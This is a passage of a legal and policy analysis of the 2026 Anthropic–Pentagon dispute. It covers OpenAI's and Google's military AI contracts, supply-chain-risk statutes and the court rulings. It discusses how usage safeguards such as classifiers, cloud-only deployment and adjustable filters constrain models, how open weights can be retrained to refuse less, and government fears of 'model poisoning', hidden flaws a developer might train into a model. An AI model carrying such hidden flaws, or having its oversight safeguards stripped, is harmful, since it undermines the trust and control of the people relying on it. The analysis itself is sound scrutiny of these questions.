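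Suppose an analyst uploads a table of phone locations and asks which phones were near a protest and where those phones were overnight. A contractual ban depends on somebody reporting this, while a classifier might block the request immediately. But the classifier receives only the request and the table, which may not show whether the phones belong to Americans, whether a broker sold the records or whether a judge approved the search. It would probably catch a crude abuse more easily than a use whose legality depends on facts outside the conversation.

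OpenAI also controls where its models run. The agreement covers only cloud servers and excludes "edge devices", meaning equipment in the field such as a drone's own computer. OpenAI says a fully autonomous weapon would need the model on the device. This is reasonable for a drone that must keep fighting after the enemy jams its radio link, but a model on a server could still send targets to a drone while the link holds. The rule therefore blocks only one way of building such a weapon, and that way hardly works yet. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that a researcher at Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, said current language models are too large and slow for a drone.

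As a last safeguard, OpenAI says that engineers with security clearances will help the government use the system and that cleared safety researchers will be "in the loop". Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages of contract documents that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. Under the contract version dated 27 February, OpenAI's engineers help military staff set up and use the system, and may work in "warfighting support settings" such as combatant commands. Their main job, then, is to make the product useful. They might still notice misuse, but it is unclear whether they could act on it. A section called "System Oversight" may contain the answer, but the government redacted all of it.

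The documents also led to a dispute about refusals. *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026) reports that in one contract modification the Pentagon asked for a model with "minimal refusal rates". According to a separate document, both sides signed a version of that modification on 6 February. A government lawyer confirmed that the text with the refusal clause was final, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. OpenAI says that the text was a draft, that it rejected the clause and that the Pentagon agreed to remove it. This may well be true, although none of the released documents is marked as a draft. On either account, the Pentagon had asked OpenAI for fewer refusals, so control over refusals mattered in the negotiations.

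It is strange that the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's safeguards if they work as OpenAI describes. Michael had called Anthropic a threat because it might interfere with Claude during a war, yet OpenAI says it runs and updates its own classifiers. It could presumably block a use during an operation, which is more practical power than Anthropic had asked for. The secret parts of the contract may restrict this power. CNBC, cited by The Intercept, reported that Altman told staff on 3 March that Hegseth would have ultimate authority over how the Pentagon uses the technology. Alternatively, officials may have objected less to a supplier's filters than to one that stated its conditions and argued about them in public.

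### Google's agreement of 27 April

Google amended an existing contract to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to The Information, a technology news site. Reuters said in a story carried by The Jerusalem Post that it could not verify the terms, but a source confirmed the basic "all lawful use" agreement to Axios (*Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal*, 2026).

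The leaked text lists two uses for which the system "is not intended" and "should not be used": domestic mass surveillance, and autonomous weapons without "appropriate human oversight". The Decoder's *Google signs AI deal with the Pentagon* quotes Charlie Bullock, a lawyer at the Institute for Law and AI, who believes that this language has no legal force. He thinks it marks such uses as unwelcome but does not make them a breach of contract. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center, a legal institute at New York University, added that "appropriate human oversight" need not mean that a person intervenes between finding a target and firing at it. The contract also gives Google no right "to control or veto" the government's lawful operational decisions.

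Google's technical limits are weaker too, because the company must help adjust its safety settings and filters when the government asks. Bullock told Nolan that if a safeguard stops the government from doing something lawful, Google has to remove it. If he is right, the Pentagon effectively controls both the contractual and the technical limits on Gemini.

Google can still refuse to build particular things. In February, after an internal ethics review, it left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Tom's Hardware. Leaving the contest doesn't stop the Pentagon from using Gemini in other weapons.

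### The agreements of May 2026

On 1 May the Pentagon announced agreements with seven companies to use their technology on classified networks for "lawful operational use", DW reported. The companies were OpenAI, Google, SpaceX (which now includes xAI), Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and the startup Reflection. The software company Oracle soon became the eighth. Amazon and Microsoft were to provide computing infrastructure, while Nvidia and the three earlier signatories would provide models, according to Curry (2026), in *Pentagon Adds Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon, and Reflection AI to Classified AI Push*. The Pentagon said it wanted several suppliers to avoid depending on one.

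Reflection is an unusual choice because it had not publicly released a model and is developing open-source AI. Open-source developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, so anyone with enough skill can retrain the model to refuse fewer requests and run it anywhere. If the Pentagon gets the weights of Reflection's models, the company will have hardly any technical control over them, whatever the terms of its contract.

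Nobody outside the government and the companies can compare the terms in full. In a letter to Hegseth on 6 July, the Democratic senator Elizabeth Warren (2026) complained that the Pentagon had told Congress almost nothing about the contracts beyond the phrase "lawful operational use". She asked whether all eight companies had the same terms, whether OpenAI's had changed since February, and whether the Pentagon had offered any of them language it had not offered Anthropic. The last question has some basis, because Amodei reportedly wrote that the Pentagon had wanted to delete a clause on bulk data from Anthropic's draft, yet within days the Pentagon accepted OpenAI's clause on purchased data.

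The documents released in September do not settle the issue she raised. They contain no "System Oversight" section for Google or xAI, but one may exist, because Biddle notes that The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' papers on classified networks. In September OpenAI still said that its signed agreement contained all three red lines. Its business with the Pentagon had also grown. Tucker (2026) reports in *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today* that on 31 August the Pentagon approved an OpenAI product for unclassified work after months of security testing.

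### How employees responded

Many employees of competing developers sided with Anthropic. More than 900 people at Google publicly urged their company to support Anthropic's red lines, according to The Decoder. On 9 March, hours after Anthropic sued the government, employees of OpenAI and Google filed an amicus brief, a submission from outsiders with an interest in a case. Gizmodo's *Google and OpenAI Just Filed a Legal Brief in Support of Anthropic* counted 37 signatories, including Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist. They signed in a personal capacity, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight*, although Gizmodo's headline names their companies.

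The signatories warned that punishing a leading American AI company would harm the country's "industrial and scientific competitiveness" (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI and Google employees back Anthropic over basic human rights safeguards*). Employees of OpenAI and Google also filed a brief in the federal appeals court (MLex, *OpenAI, Google employees support Anthropic's AI 'red lines'*). OpenAI's management also opposed the punishment. It told the government that Anthropic should not be designated a supply-chain risk and asked the Pentagon to offer every developer the terms that OpenAI had accepted.

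OpenAI's deal led to staff dissent, a customer boycott and at least one senior resignation. Altman apologised for the "sloppy and opportunistic" agreement, Nolan reports, and the company renegotiated part of it. Staff pressure may have contributed to this, but customers and outside lawyers were also complaining at the time.

More than 600 Google employees wrote to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, on the day the company signed. They wanted Google to reject all classified work because its own staff could not know how the military was using the technology. The letter later gathered about 1,000 signatures. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote on X that he had spent two months trying to prevent the deal and called the result "shameful".

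Google kept the agreement. It told staff in a memo that it "proudly" works with the military, and a DeepMind researcher complained to Nolan that the company never clearly told them it had signed. Employees had more power in 2018, when their protests led Google to give up Project Maven, a Pentagon programme to analyse drone footage. A former employee who resigned over Maven said Google has since closed many internal mailing lists and layoffs have made it harder for staff to organise.

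### Substance or wording?

The table compares the public terms with the ones Anthropic wanted.

| Company | Surveillance of Americans | Autonomous weapons | Who decides | How it is enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No intentional domestic surveillance, including with purchased data | Models may not direct them independently where law or policy requires human control | The Pentagon, within the law; OpenAI says it controls the safeguards | Termination, classifiers, cloud-only use, cleared staff |
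| Google | "Should not" be used for mass surveillance | "Should not" be used without appropriate human oversight | The Pentagon; Google has no veto | Apparently unenforceable; Google adjusts filters on request |
| xAI (SpaceX) | No specific limit made public | No specific limit made public | The Pentagon, within the law | Unknown |
| Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle | No specific limit made public | No specific limit made public | The Pentagon, within the law | Unknown |
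| Anthropic (terms it wanted) | No mass surveillance | No lethal autonomous warfare | The Pentagon, outside the two bans | The contract; no access after deployment |

There is a good case that the companies differ mainly in wording. They all accepted the same basic standard, and the limits that OpenAI and Google describe depend heavily on existing law or on vague words such as "deliberate" and "appropriate". The Pentagon would normally be the first to interpret both the law and those words. Axios notes that Google and OpenAI claim the same red lines even though their contracts are quite different, which suggests that red lines are easy to announce. On this view, OpenAI got the deal that Anthropic turned down, with wording that looks better.

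The public terms of OpenAI, Google and xAI would probably allow an approved drone system that picks its own targets in an area chosen by a commander. Only Anthropic's restriction would clearly have prevented its model, Claude, from running such a system. OpenAI's rule that its models run only in the cloud might also prevent this use, depending on how the engineers built the system.

The agreements seem to differ more in substance on surveillance. If a defence agency wanted a model to build profiles of millions of Americans from purchased location records, xAI has no known term against it. Google's contract discourages such work, but Google would apparently have to loosen any filter that blocked it, provided the project was lawful. OpenAI's amended clause seems to forbid it, since building such profiles would be hard to call accidental. OpenAI could also block the work or end the contract.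 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told Nolan that Google's agreement looked "strictly weaker" than OpenAI's on the available evidence.

OpenAI therefore probably kept something that Google gave up. How much depends on text that the public has not seen, and Bullock warned that other parts of the contract could undermine the published assurances. The redacted section on oversight would be the most useful to see, because OpenAI's claim to have done better than Anthropic depends on OpenAI being able to detect and stop forbidden uses.

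## By what legal means can the government put pressure on a developer?

The government can stop buying from a developer, change the terms on which it buys, ban the developer's products from its systems, or order the developer to supply them. In 2026 it took the first three measures against Anthropic, while Hegseth only threatened the fourth. Each measure has its own legal conditions, and the measures differ greatly in how much they affect companies that merely use Claude.

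### Ending a contract

An agency can change suppliers without a special reason or a finding that the supplier did anything wrong. It can let a contract run out, and most federal contracts also allow the government to end them early for its own convenience if it pays for the work already done. The supplier gets whatever notice the contract requires. Anthropic's Pentagon award was an other transaction agreement, which sets its own rules for early termination. A supplier that believes the government owes it money can usually go to a board of contract appeals or the Court of Federal Claims, but it will rarely win the work back.

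Free speech protections are the main limit on this pressure. In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), the Supreme Court protected contractors from losing their contracts in retaliation for speaking on public matters, although courts must weigh that speech against the government's needs as a customer. In August, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California noted that the government's lawyer in Anthropic's case was "reticent to offer" a yes or no when asked whether it would be unconstitutional to end a contract purely to stop criticism of the president.

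The Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic after the designation, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. But the government later argued in California that Anthropic had not yet lost its federal contracts. The most likely explanation is that the California court's March injunction had restored the status quo. Anthropic never disputed that the Pentagon could stop using Claude and choose another supplier.

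### Changing the standard terms

An agency can also require every supplier to accept a contract term. Hegseth did this in January, when he ordered the Pentagon to include any-lawful-use language in its AI contracts. An agency can do this without finding that a particular supplier is dangerous or unreliable. The clause binds only companies that sign it, so the Pentagon needs a supplier's consent to add it to an existing contract. But a supplier whose contract is about to expire has little choice if it wants another.

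Agencies normally publish important new purchasing rules for public comment, though officials can also negotiate a term one contract at a time. A company that wants to bid can protest the terms before the award, either to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, or to the Court of Federal Claims. It would have to show that the agency was asking for more than it reasonably needed, which is difficult when the agency wants to use the product for any legal purpose.

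In March 2026, GSA proposed a civilian counterpart, "Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems", and invited comments. The draft would have given the government a licence to use a supplier's AI system for any lawful government purpose. It would also have barred the system from refusing work because of the supplier's discretionary policies. A developer might have had to retrain its model to comply. The draft was not binding, because a clause has no force until an agency puts it into a contract.

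### An order from the president

The president can tell agencies how to use the purchasing powers they already have, without publishing findings or warning the supplier. Trump's order of 27 February cited no statute and applied to every agency. It would have stopped the National Endowment for the Arts from using Claude to design its website, as the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California observed in March.

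Trump addressed the order to agencies, but some officials applied it to contractors too. The court's August ruling quotes State Department instructions to cancel everything with Anthropic and "strip them out as a sub" (subcontractor). The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, told its teams to pause any work it was funding that used Anthropic's AI. Courts are reluctant to give orders to a president, so a company in this position usually sues the agencies that carry out his instructions, as Anthropic did in federal district court in California.

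The government ordinarily shuts a company out of its work through debarment, a formal ban for contractors that have, for example, committed fraud or seriously broken their contracts. The company gets notice and a chance to oppose the ban before it becomes final. Debarment also affects private business, since contractors generally may not give a debarred company a subcontract worth more than $45,000, except for ordinary off-the-shelf products. Refusing a contract term is not misconduct of this kind, and Anthropic had no comparable hearing before Trump announced his ban.

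### What counts as a supply-chain risk

Sections 3252 and 4713 both let an agency exclude a supplier because of "supply chain risk", but they define the term differently. Section 3252, the U.S. Code's *Requirements for information relating to supply chain risk*, defines it as the danger that an adversary might "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" a national security system.

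The definition requires a hostile actor, a harmful act, a stage in the system's life when it happens, and an effect. Suppose a foreign intelligence service bribes a factory worker to hide a transmitter in a router bound for a military headquarters. The intelligence service is the adversary, and the transmitter is the unwanted function. The act happens during manufacturing, one of the listed stages, which run from design to maintenance. The effect is that the intelligence service can "surveil" the system. The definition also covers acts that deny, disrupt or otherwise degrade how a system works.

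Section 4713 of the U.S. Code, *Authorities relating to mitigating supply chain risks*, is broader in almost every respect. "Any person" can create the risk, including a friendly American company. Its list of harmful acts includes extracting data and ends with "otherwise manipulate" instead of "otherwise subvert". The stages it covers continue until the product is retired, and the product can be nearly any information technology the agency buys.

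These differences matter a great deal for a developer that openly restricts its product. Such a company does not much resemble an adversary subverting a system, because subversion usually involves deceit. But a developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is, in a sense, manipulating its design to deny a function. Whether this is enough depends on whether "manipulate" and "deny" are neutral words or imply bad intentions.

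The federal appeals court in Washington chose the neutral meanings in September, according to CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical account by a technology trade association that supported Anthropic in the case. On this reading, manipulating something can simply mean operating or controlling it skilfully. Frazier (2026), in *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, argues that Congress's wording indicates a different kind of threat. The neutral reading is very broad, because almost every software company decides what its product will and won't do. If all of them can meet the definition, suppliers have to rely on the other conditions in section 4713 for protection.

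### Designation under section 3252

Only the secretary of defence and the secretaries of the Army, Navy and Air Force can use section 3252. Before using it, a secretary must consult procurement officials and decide in writing that the exclusion is necessary to protect national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. The secretary must also send Congress a summary of the risk assessment and explain which less intrusive measures he or she considered.

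Until December 2024 the statute also required a risk assessment by the under secretary for intelligence. Congress removed this step, but the Pentagon's regulations still required it in 2026, and it became one of the disputed points in California.

Section 3252 gives the supplier no right to a hearing before the exclusion. The California court supposed that Congress was thinking mainly of foreign enemies, who generally have no such right under the Constitution. The secretary may withhold his reasons if disclosing them would endanger national security more than withholding them. In that case the law bars bid protests, the usual way to challenge how an agency awards a contract. Hegseth gave Anthropic 30 days to appeal to the Pentagon, but the exclusion took effect immediately.

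The exclusion applies to national security systems, such as those used for intelligence, commanding troops or controlling weapons, and to information technology bought for inclusion in them. For these systems, the Pentagon can reject the supplier's bids and forbid contractors to use it as a subcontractor. Section 3252 does not let the Pentagon stop other agencies from buying the supplier's product or make contractors stop using it in the rest of their business. A supplier can challenge the designation in federal district court under the Administrative Procedure Act, which lets judges set aside agency decisions that are arbitrary or exceed the agency's legal authority.

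### Designation under section 4713

Section 4713 covers more systems than section 3252 but gives the supplier more rights. Congress passed it in 2018, and the head of any executive agency can use it until the end of 2033. It covers cloud services, telecommunications, and any software or equipment that contains information technology, if the purchase involves requirements or judgements about supply-chain risk. The Pentagon could therefore use it to keep a supplier out of a warehouse database that holds no secrets.

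Normally, the agency's heads of purchasing and information technology must jointly recommend action against a significant risk. The supplier then receives notice, with as much of the reasoning as security allows, and has 30 days to reply. The agency head may exclude the supplier only after considering the reply and deciding that exclusion is necessary and that nothing milder is reasonably available. The agency must explain the decision to Congress and review it every year.

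The agency head can act before hearing from the supplier if there is an urgent national security interest. As soon as practicable after dealing with the emergency, the agency must still give the supplier notice, consider its answer and change the decision if appropriate. It must also tell Congress within seven days of any exclusion.

Hegseth used this urgent procedure (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). Anthropic received its notice on 4 March but did not see the determination until 19 March. A company can hardly answer a finding it has not read, so the urgent procedure makes the 30-day reply much less useful, at least in the early weeks when customers are deciding whether to leave.

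A supplier has 60 days to challenge an exclusion under section 4713, and only the federal appeals court in Washington can hear the case. This is why Anthropic sued in two courts over what it saw as a single decision. The exclusion covers only purchases by the agency that made it, including work by that agency's contractors, so Hegseth's designation did not by itself stop the State Department from buying Claude.

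### Compulsion under the Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require a company to accept contracts that he considers necessary or appropriate for national defence, and to fill them before other customers' orders. He must find that the company can do the work, but he does not have to hold a hearing first or find that the company has misbehaved. A company has at most a few weeks to accept or reject such an order, and deliberate disobedience is a crime punishable by a fine or up to a year in prison. The Act provides no special court for objections, so a company would probably take them to a federal district court.

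The government had already used the Act on AI developers. President Biden's 2023 executive order relied on it to make companies report on their most powerful models and share safety test results. Trump revoked that order in January 2025. In February 2026, Hegseth threatened to go much further and use the Act to make Anthropic supply Claude without the two restrictions, but he never did.

It is uncertain whether the Act would have allowed this. The Commerce Department's rules generally let a company reject an order if the customer will not meet the company's regular terms of sale, or if the company does not supply the product. Anthropic could have argued that its usage policy was one of those terms and that it had no version of Claude for autonomous warfare. The government could have replied that Claude was the same product with or without the policy, and that the Commerce Department can override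 a refusal.

The government's position would have been strongest if it had asked Anthropic only to remove the contractual bans. The California court found that the usage policy for Pentagon work was "purely" contractual, so Anthropic could have lifted it without changing the model. If Claude itself then refused a task, the government would have had to make Anthropic train a different model, which is a bigger demand than ordering it to sell one that already exists.

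### Can a supplier be essential and dangerous?

Hegseth's threats to compel Anthropic and to exclude it rested on nearly opposite claims. Compelling the company would also have deepened the military's dependence on it, which the designation was supposed to end.

The government has a reasonable answer if the danger comes from Anthropic's restrictions. Claude would then be valuable when it does everything the law allows, but dangerous when it might refuse in the middle of an operation. The government could end that danger by removing either the restrictions or Claude. The military's dependence on Claude makes the danger worse, because a refusal does the most harm where there is no substitute.

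The acting attorney general took roughly this position in April, arguing that the military needs full access to any Anthropic models in its sensitive systems, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of ‘advanced AI tools’ in Iran conflict*. The appeals court also emphasised the restrictions in its September opinion, noting that limits built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

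This answer does not work if the danger is secret sabotage. A company hostile enough to poison its own model would hardly become trustworthy when ordered to supply it under threat of prosecution. Yet the government's lawyers in California argued that Anthropic might "surreptitiously" alter a future model whatever the contract allowed. If they were right, Anthropic could not have removed the risk by accepting all the Pentagon's terms, and forcing it to supply new models would have been reckless.

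### One contractor, three uses of Claude

Suppose a contractor builds a system that helps military intelligence officers sort reports. Claude runs inside the system and summarises the reports. The contractor's engineers write some of the system's software with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, under an ordinary company licence. Separately, the contractor sells navigation equipment to private boat owners, and a chatbot based on Claude answers their questions.

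| Measure | Claude inside the system | Claude Code for the system's software | Chatbot for boat owners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ending Anthropic's own contract | Not directly | No | No |
| Any-lawful-use clause | Yes | Probably not | No |
| Trump's order to agencies | Yes, after the phase-out | Unclear | No |
| Section 3252 | Yes | No | No |
| Section 4713 | Yes | Unclear | No |
| Defense Production Act | Could force Anthropic to keep supplying it | Unlikely | No |
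| Hegseth's post on X | Yes | Yes | Yes |

If the Pentagon ended only its own contract with Anthropic, a contractor that uses Claude in a system for the Pentagon could keep its separate agreement with Anthropic. To remove Claude from the system, the Pentagon would have to change its contract with the contractor. Under an any-lawful-use clause, the contractor would have to find a model whose developer accepts the clause. Under the Defense Production Act, the contractor might have to pass the government's order on to Anthropic, since suppliers of this kind often sell to the Pentagon through other companies.

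Claude Code, the programming tool, is the hardest case. The government's lawyer conceded in March that section 3252 does not stop a contractor from using it under a general licence to write software for a national security system. This fits the Pentagon's regulations, which exclude equipment that a contractor acquires "incidental to a contract". But section 4713 covers services with "embedded or incidental information technology". A software licence is not obviously a subcontract, so the Pentagon might lack the power to forbid one, but the contractor's lawyers could not be sure.

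Code that Claude has already written also poses a practical problem, because once engineers have edited it and mixed it with their own, nobody may know which lines came from Claude. Trade associations told the California court that their members did not know whether the Pentagon would reject finished products containing such code. Small developers had a similar worry about open-source libraries, the freely shared components found in most modern software.

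None of the statutes applies to the chatbot. Only Hegseth's post covered it, by banning all commercial dealings with Anthropic. In March the government's lawyer told the California court that he knew of no statute authorising the ban and that the statement had "absolutely no legal effect at all". When asked why Hegseth had made it, the lawyer said he didn't know.

### Informal pressure

A statement without legal effect can still change what companies do. The government refused to agree to a court order against Hegseth's boycott, and its lawyer said the Pentagon would "take action as needed". The Pentagon has wide freedom to choose contractors, so it could have enforced the boycott by quietly passing over companies that kept working with Anthropic. A contractor that earns most of its income from the military might reasonably stop using Anthropic's chatbot to avoid that risk.

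More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it, according to the company's evidence in California. Deals worth hundreds of millions of dollars stalled, and one major law firm told clients to audit their "Anthropic exposure now". These losses followed both the formal measures and the public attacks, so the harm done by the attacks alone cannot be determined. The government pointed to Anthropic's growth in the following months, but by then the March injunction was protecting the company.

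Lawyers can add to the effect by advising caution. Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors* reports that after the September ruling, attorneys at Blank Rome suggested contractors assess whether to stop using Anthropic's products entirely. This is prudent advice for a client that cannot risk a dispute with the Pentagon, but a contractor that stopped using them entirely would give up uses of Claude that neither section 3252 nor section 4713 prohibits.

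Officials may criticise a company, and a customer may warn a supplier that it will take its business elsewhere. But in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), the Supreme Court held that the Constitution forbids officials from coercing private companies into punishing someone's speech on their behalf. In that case, a New York regulator was accused of pressing insurers to drop the NRA. Anthropic could point to public posts and a formal designation as evidence. A company that loses a future contract after criticising the government may never learn who made the decision or why, and without that evidence it would struggle to bring a case.

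## Were the measures against Anthropic lawful?

Two federal courts have given different answers. In August 2026 a judge in San Francisco held that almost everything the government had done to Anthropic was unlawful, including Trump's order to the agencies, Hegseth's boycott and the designation under section 3252. In September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under section 4713 by two votes to one. For now, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it, but the government cannot enforce the wider bans. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the Washington case.

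### Why there were two cases

Congress assigned challenges under the two statutes Hegseth used to different courts. Challenges under section 3252 go to a federal district court, and those under section 4713 go to the Court of Appeals for the District of Columbia Circuit. Anthropic filed challenges in both courts on 9 March.

In the larger case, in San Francisco, Anthropic also sued more than a dozen civilian agencies. It argued that the government had punished it for its speech, denied it a hearing and broken procurement law, and that Trump had no authority for his order. In Washington it could challenge only the section 4713 decision. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, Anthropic again alleged retaliation and a lack of evidence, and that Hegseth had exceeded his powers under the statute. In both courts the government's reasons came mainly from Michael's memorandum of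 2 March.

Free-speech groups supported Anthropic in both cases. In San Francisco, FIRE, the digital-rights group EFF, the libertarian Cato Institute and others filed the *Brief of Amici Curiae the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression* (2026). In Washington, the civil liberties organisations ACLU and CDT (2026) filed a brief, and former judges, former heads of the armed services and Catholic theologians also took Anthropic's side there. The government had one outside brief, from Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to Trump. This imbalance suggests that the designation alarmed a wide range of people, but it is weak evidence of what the statute means, and the government still won in Washington.

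### The March injunction

Judge Rita Lin, who heard the San Francisco case, ruled first. On 26 March she issued a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until the court decides the case and protects a party that will probably win. In her 43-page opinion, she called the government's position "Orwellian", according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*.

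Chambers' *The Department’s War with Anthropic* quotes Lin calling Trump's order "a permanent debarment with absolutely no pre- or post-deprivation process", meaning that the government had shut Anthropic out of federal work without letting it respond before or afterwards. Lin also noted that the Pentagon had skipped a risk assessment required by its own regulations, and she suspected that officials had put together the whole file after Hegseth announced the result.

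The government's lawyers had already given up much of what Hegseth had announced. According to Mondaq's *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk Designation*, they told the court that the section 3252 designation applied only where Anthropic was a formal subcontractor on a particular Pentagon project, and that contractors could keep using Claude for all their non-Pentagon work.

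The injunction put Anthropic back where it had been on 27 February. The Pentagon did not have to use Claude and could still lawfully switch to another supplier. The government appealed on 2 April to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, but did not ask for an emergency stay. That counted against it in August, when Lin refused its request for a seven-day pause before the final order took effect, because the government had complied with the injunction for five months without identifying any harm.

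### Retaliation for speech

Lin heard final arguments on 30 July. Parloff (2026) covered the hearing live for the legal site Lawfare in *Anthropic v. U.S. Department of War*. On 27 August she granted summary judgment, deciding the case without a trial because the parties did not dispute any fact that mattered. Her 59-page opinion for the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California begins with the First Amendment.

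To prove retaliation, Anthropic had to show that its speech was protected, that the government's response would deter an ordinary person from speaking, and that the speech was a substantial motive for the response. The government could still win by proving that it would have done the same thing without the speech.

The government argued that the case involved no speech, only a contract negotiation. Lin disagreed, citing *Janus v. AFSCME* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated a union's bargaining with a state as speech on matters of great public concern. Amodei had explained in essays, interviews and a public statement why he thought the government should not use AI in certain ways, so he was discussing more than the terms of one contract. The government did not dispute that its measures would deter others from speaking.

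Lin inferred the motive mostly from the officials' own words. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance" and "sanctimonious rhetoric". Michael complained in his memorandum that the company had "opted to publicly spat" with the Pentagon, and he cited its hostility in the press as one reason the risk had grown. Trump and Hegseth announced the punishment on social media the day after Amodei's public refusal, before anyone had written the findings that section 3252 requires. Lin thought this made little sense except as an attempt to make a public example of the company.

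The government's best reply was that it would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused without speaking publicly. Anthropic had campaigned for AI safety for years without being punished, and the measures came only when it would not drop the two restrictions. Lin answered that the military had worked under those restrictions for two years, during which it praised Claude and gave the company a top-secret clearance. Nobody had mentioned a supply-chain risk until newspapers reported the dispute.

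She also reasoned that if officials feared secret changes to Claude no matter what the contract said, as the government argued, the refusal to sign did not by itself explain the measures.

This last step is the weakest part of her argument. Hegseth had told Amodei in his ultimatum exactly how to avoid the designation, and it is hard to believe that he would have gone ahead if Amodei had signed. Nobody can be sure what Hegseth would have done if Amodei had refused without publishing anything, which is the more relevant question. But the government had the burden of proof on this point, and it had little evidence beyond its lawyers' assurance.

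The government also argued that it would not have kept negotiating after Amodei's statement if it had wanted to punish his speech. Lin disagreed. She thought officials were pursuing a contract, which Michael was close to finishing, at the same time as a public punishment, which Hegseth had already announced. In her view, they might well have quietly agreed to a deal once they had made their point.

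When the government acts as a customer, courts use a test from *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968) to weigh its needs against the speaker's rights. Lin held the test did not apply, because no ordinary customer can order every federal agency and every military contractor to stop dealing with a company. The government's lawyer had conceded that the test covers only decisions about keeping or ending contracts.

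She added that the government would also lose under the *Pickering* test. The government had identified no specific reason to think that Anthropic had interfered with military operations or planned to, and a fear that Anthropic might poison a military model could not justify banning Claude from agencies that have nothing to do with national security.

### A hearing before the penalty

Under the Fifth Amendment, the government must normally warn people and let them respond before it takes away a legal right. Damage to a reputation triggers this protection only if the person or company also loses something the law entitles it to. Lin found that Anthropic had suffered both harms, because the designation marked it as an adversary of the United States and it lost its right to compete for federal work.

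She drew heavily on *Hesai Technology v. Department of Defense*, which the Washington appeals court had decided nine days earlier. The Pentagon had put Hesai on a public list of "Chinese military companies", which made it ineligible for some contracts. The appeals court held that, because there was no particular urgency, the Pentagon should have shown Hesai the unclassified evidence and let it respond in writing before listing it. It is hard to see why an American supplier with a security clearance should get less protection than a company that the Pentagon links to China's military.

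A hearing might also have changed the result, because Michael's warning that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude during a war was based on a technical mistake. The government did not contradict Anthropic's sworn evidence that it cannot access a deployed model. To update Claude, Anthropic has to train a new model, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before they install it. Anthropic could have explained this in a letter if it had seen Michael's reasons in time.

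The government then changed its case. In a declaration of 17 March, Michael said that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he dropped this claim and discussed only the risk of new versions. By the summer the government was telling Lin that it feared "model poisoning", meaning hidden flaws that Anthropic might train into a future model, and that access to deployed models was not its "true concern".

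That fear is less far-fetched, since testers can miss a flaw that someone has hidden well. But it did not justify skipping the hearing. The Pentagon decides when to install a new model, so it could have refused every update while it heard Anthropic's response.

### Why the section 3252 designation failed

Lin dealt quickly with the boycott. The government had already admitted that no statute supported it, but asked her to ignore Hegseth's post, arguing that he could not have meant to do something he had no power to do. She refused because Hegseth, as head of the Pentagon, had given an order and said it took effect immediately. If courts overlooked such orders, an agency could avoid review by going far enough beyond the law.

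She then held that Anthropic did not fit the definition of a supply-chain risk in section 3252. She read the definition as covering covert acts, such as hiding malicious code, but not a supplier's open insistence on contract terms. Michael had written that Anthropic's restrictions amounted to an "operational veto" and that this met the definition. In court, the government relied more on the prediction that a company so hostile in public might turn to sabotage if it did not get its way.

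Lin found no evidence for the prediction. The government had conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and many software suppliers could hide something in an update. The only difference was that officials said they did not trust Anthropic. Lin thought that if distrust were enough, the Pentagon could designate any supplier that asked awkward questions, and the limits Congress had written into section 3252 would have no effect.

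The Pentagon had also skipped steps. Hegseth wrote that no less intrusive measure was available, but the file contained no sign that anyone had considered one. The statute required his letters to Congress to discuss the alternatives, but he sent identical letters to six committees that did not mention them. The under secretary for intelligence should have provided the risk assessment, but it came from Michael, who was negotiating the contract at the time.

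Michael said a reorganisation had given his office responsibility for AI risks. This may be true, but the Pentagon had not changed its regulations to reflect it. The government called all these errors harmless. Lin disagreed, because Hegseth might have decided differently if he had seen a proper assessment.

Finally, she found the designation arbitrary because the official reasons did not seem to be the real ones. Hegseth announced the designation on a Friday, but Michael did not finish the memorandum until the following Monday, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on Tuesday. The only supporting document from before the announcement was a contractor's background report of 26 February, which did not describe the dangers the Pentagon later cited. In years of earlier dealings with Anthropic, the government had recorded no concern that the company was a supply-chain risk.

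Officials had also behaved as if they did not believe the finding. Lin pointed to Hegseth's threat to compel Anthropic, Michael's "very close" email, and talks since April on how agencies could use Mythos, Anthropic's new model with strong cybersecurity abilities. Any one of these could have an innocent explanation, such as the government needing a good product from a company it disliked, but together they make it hard to believe that officials feared sabotage.

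### The claims Anthropic lost

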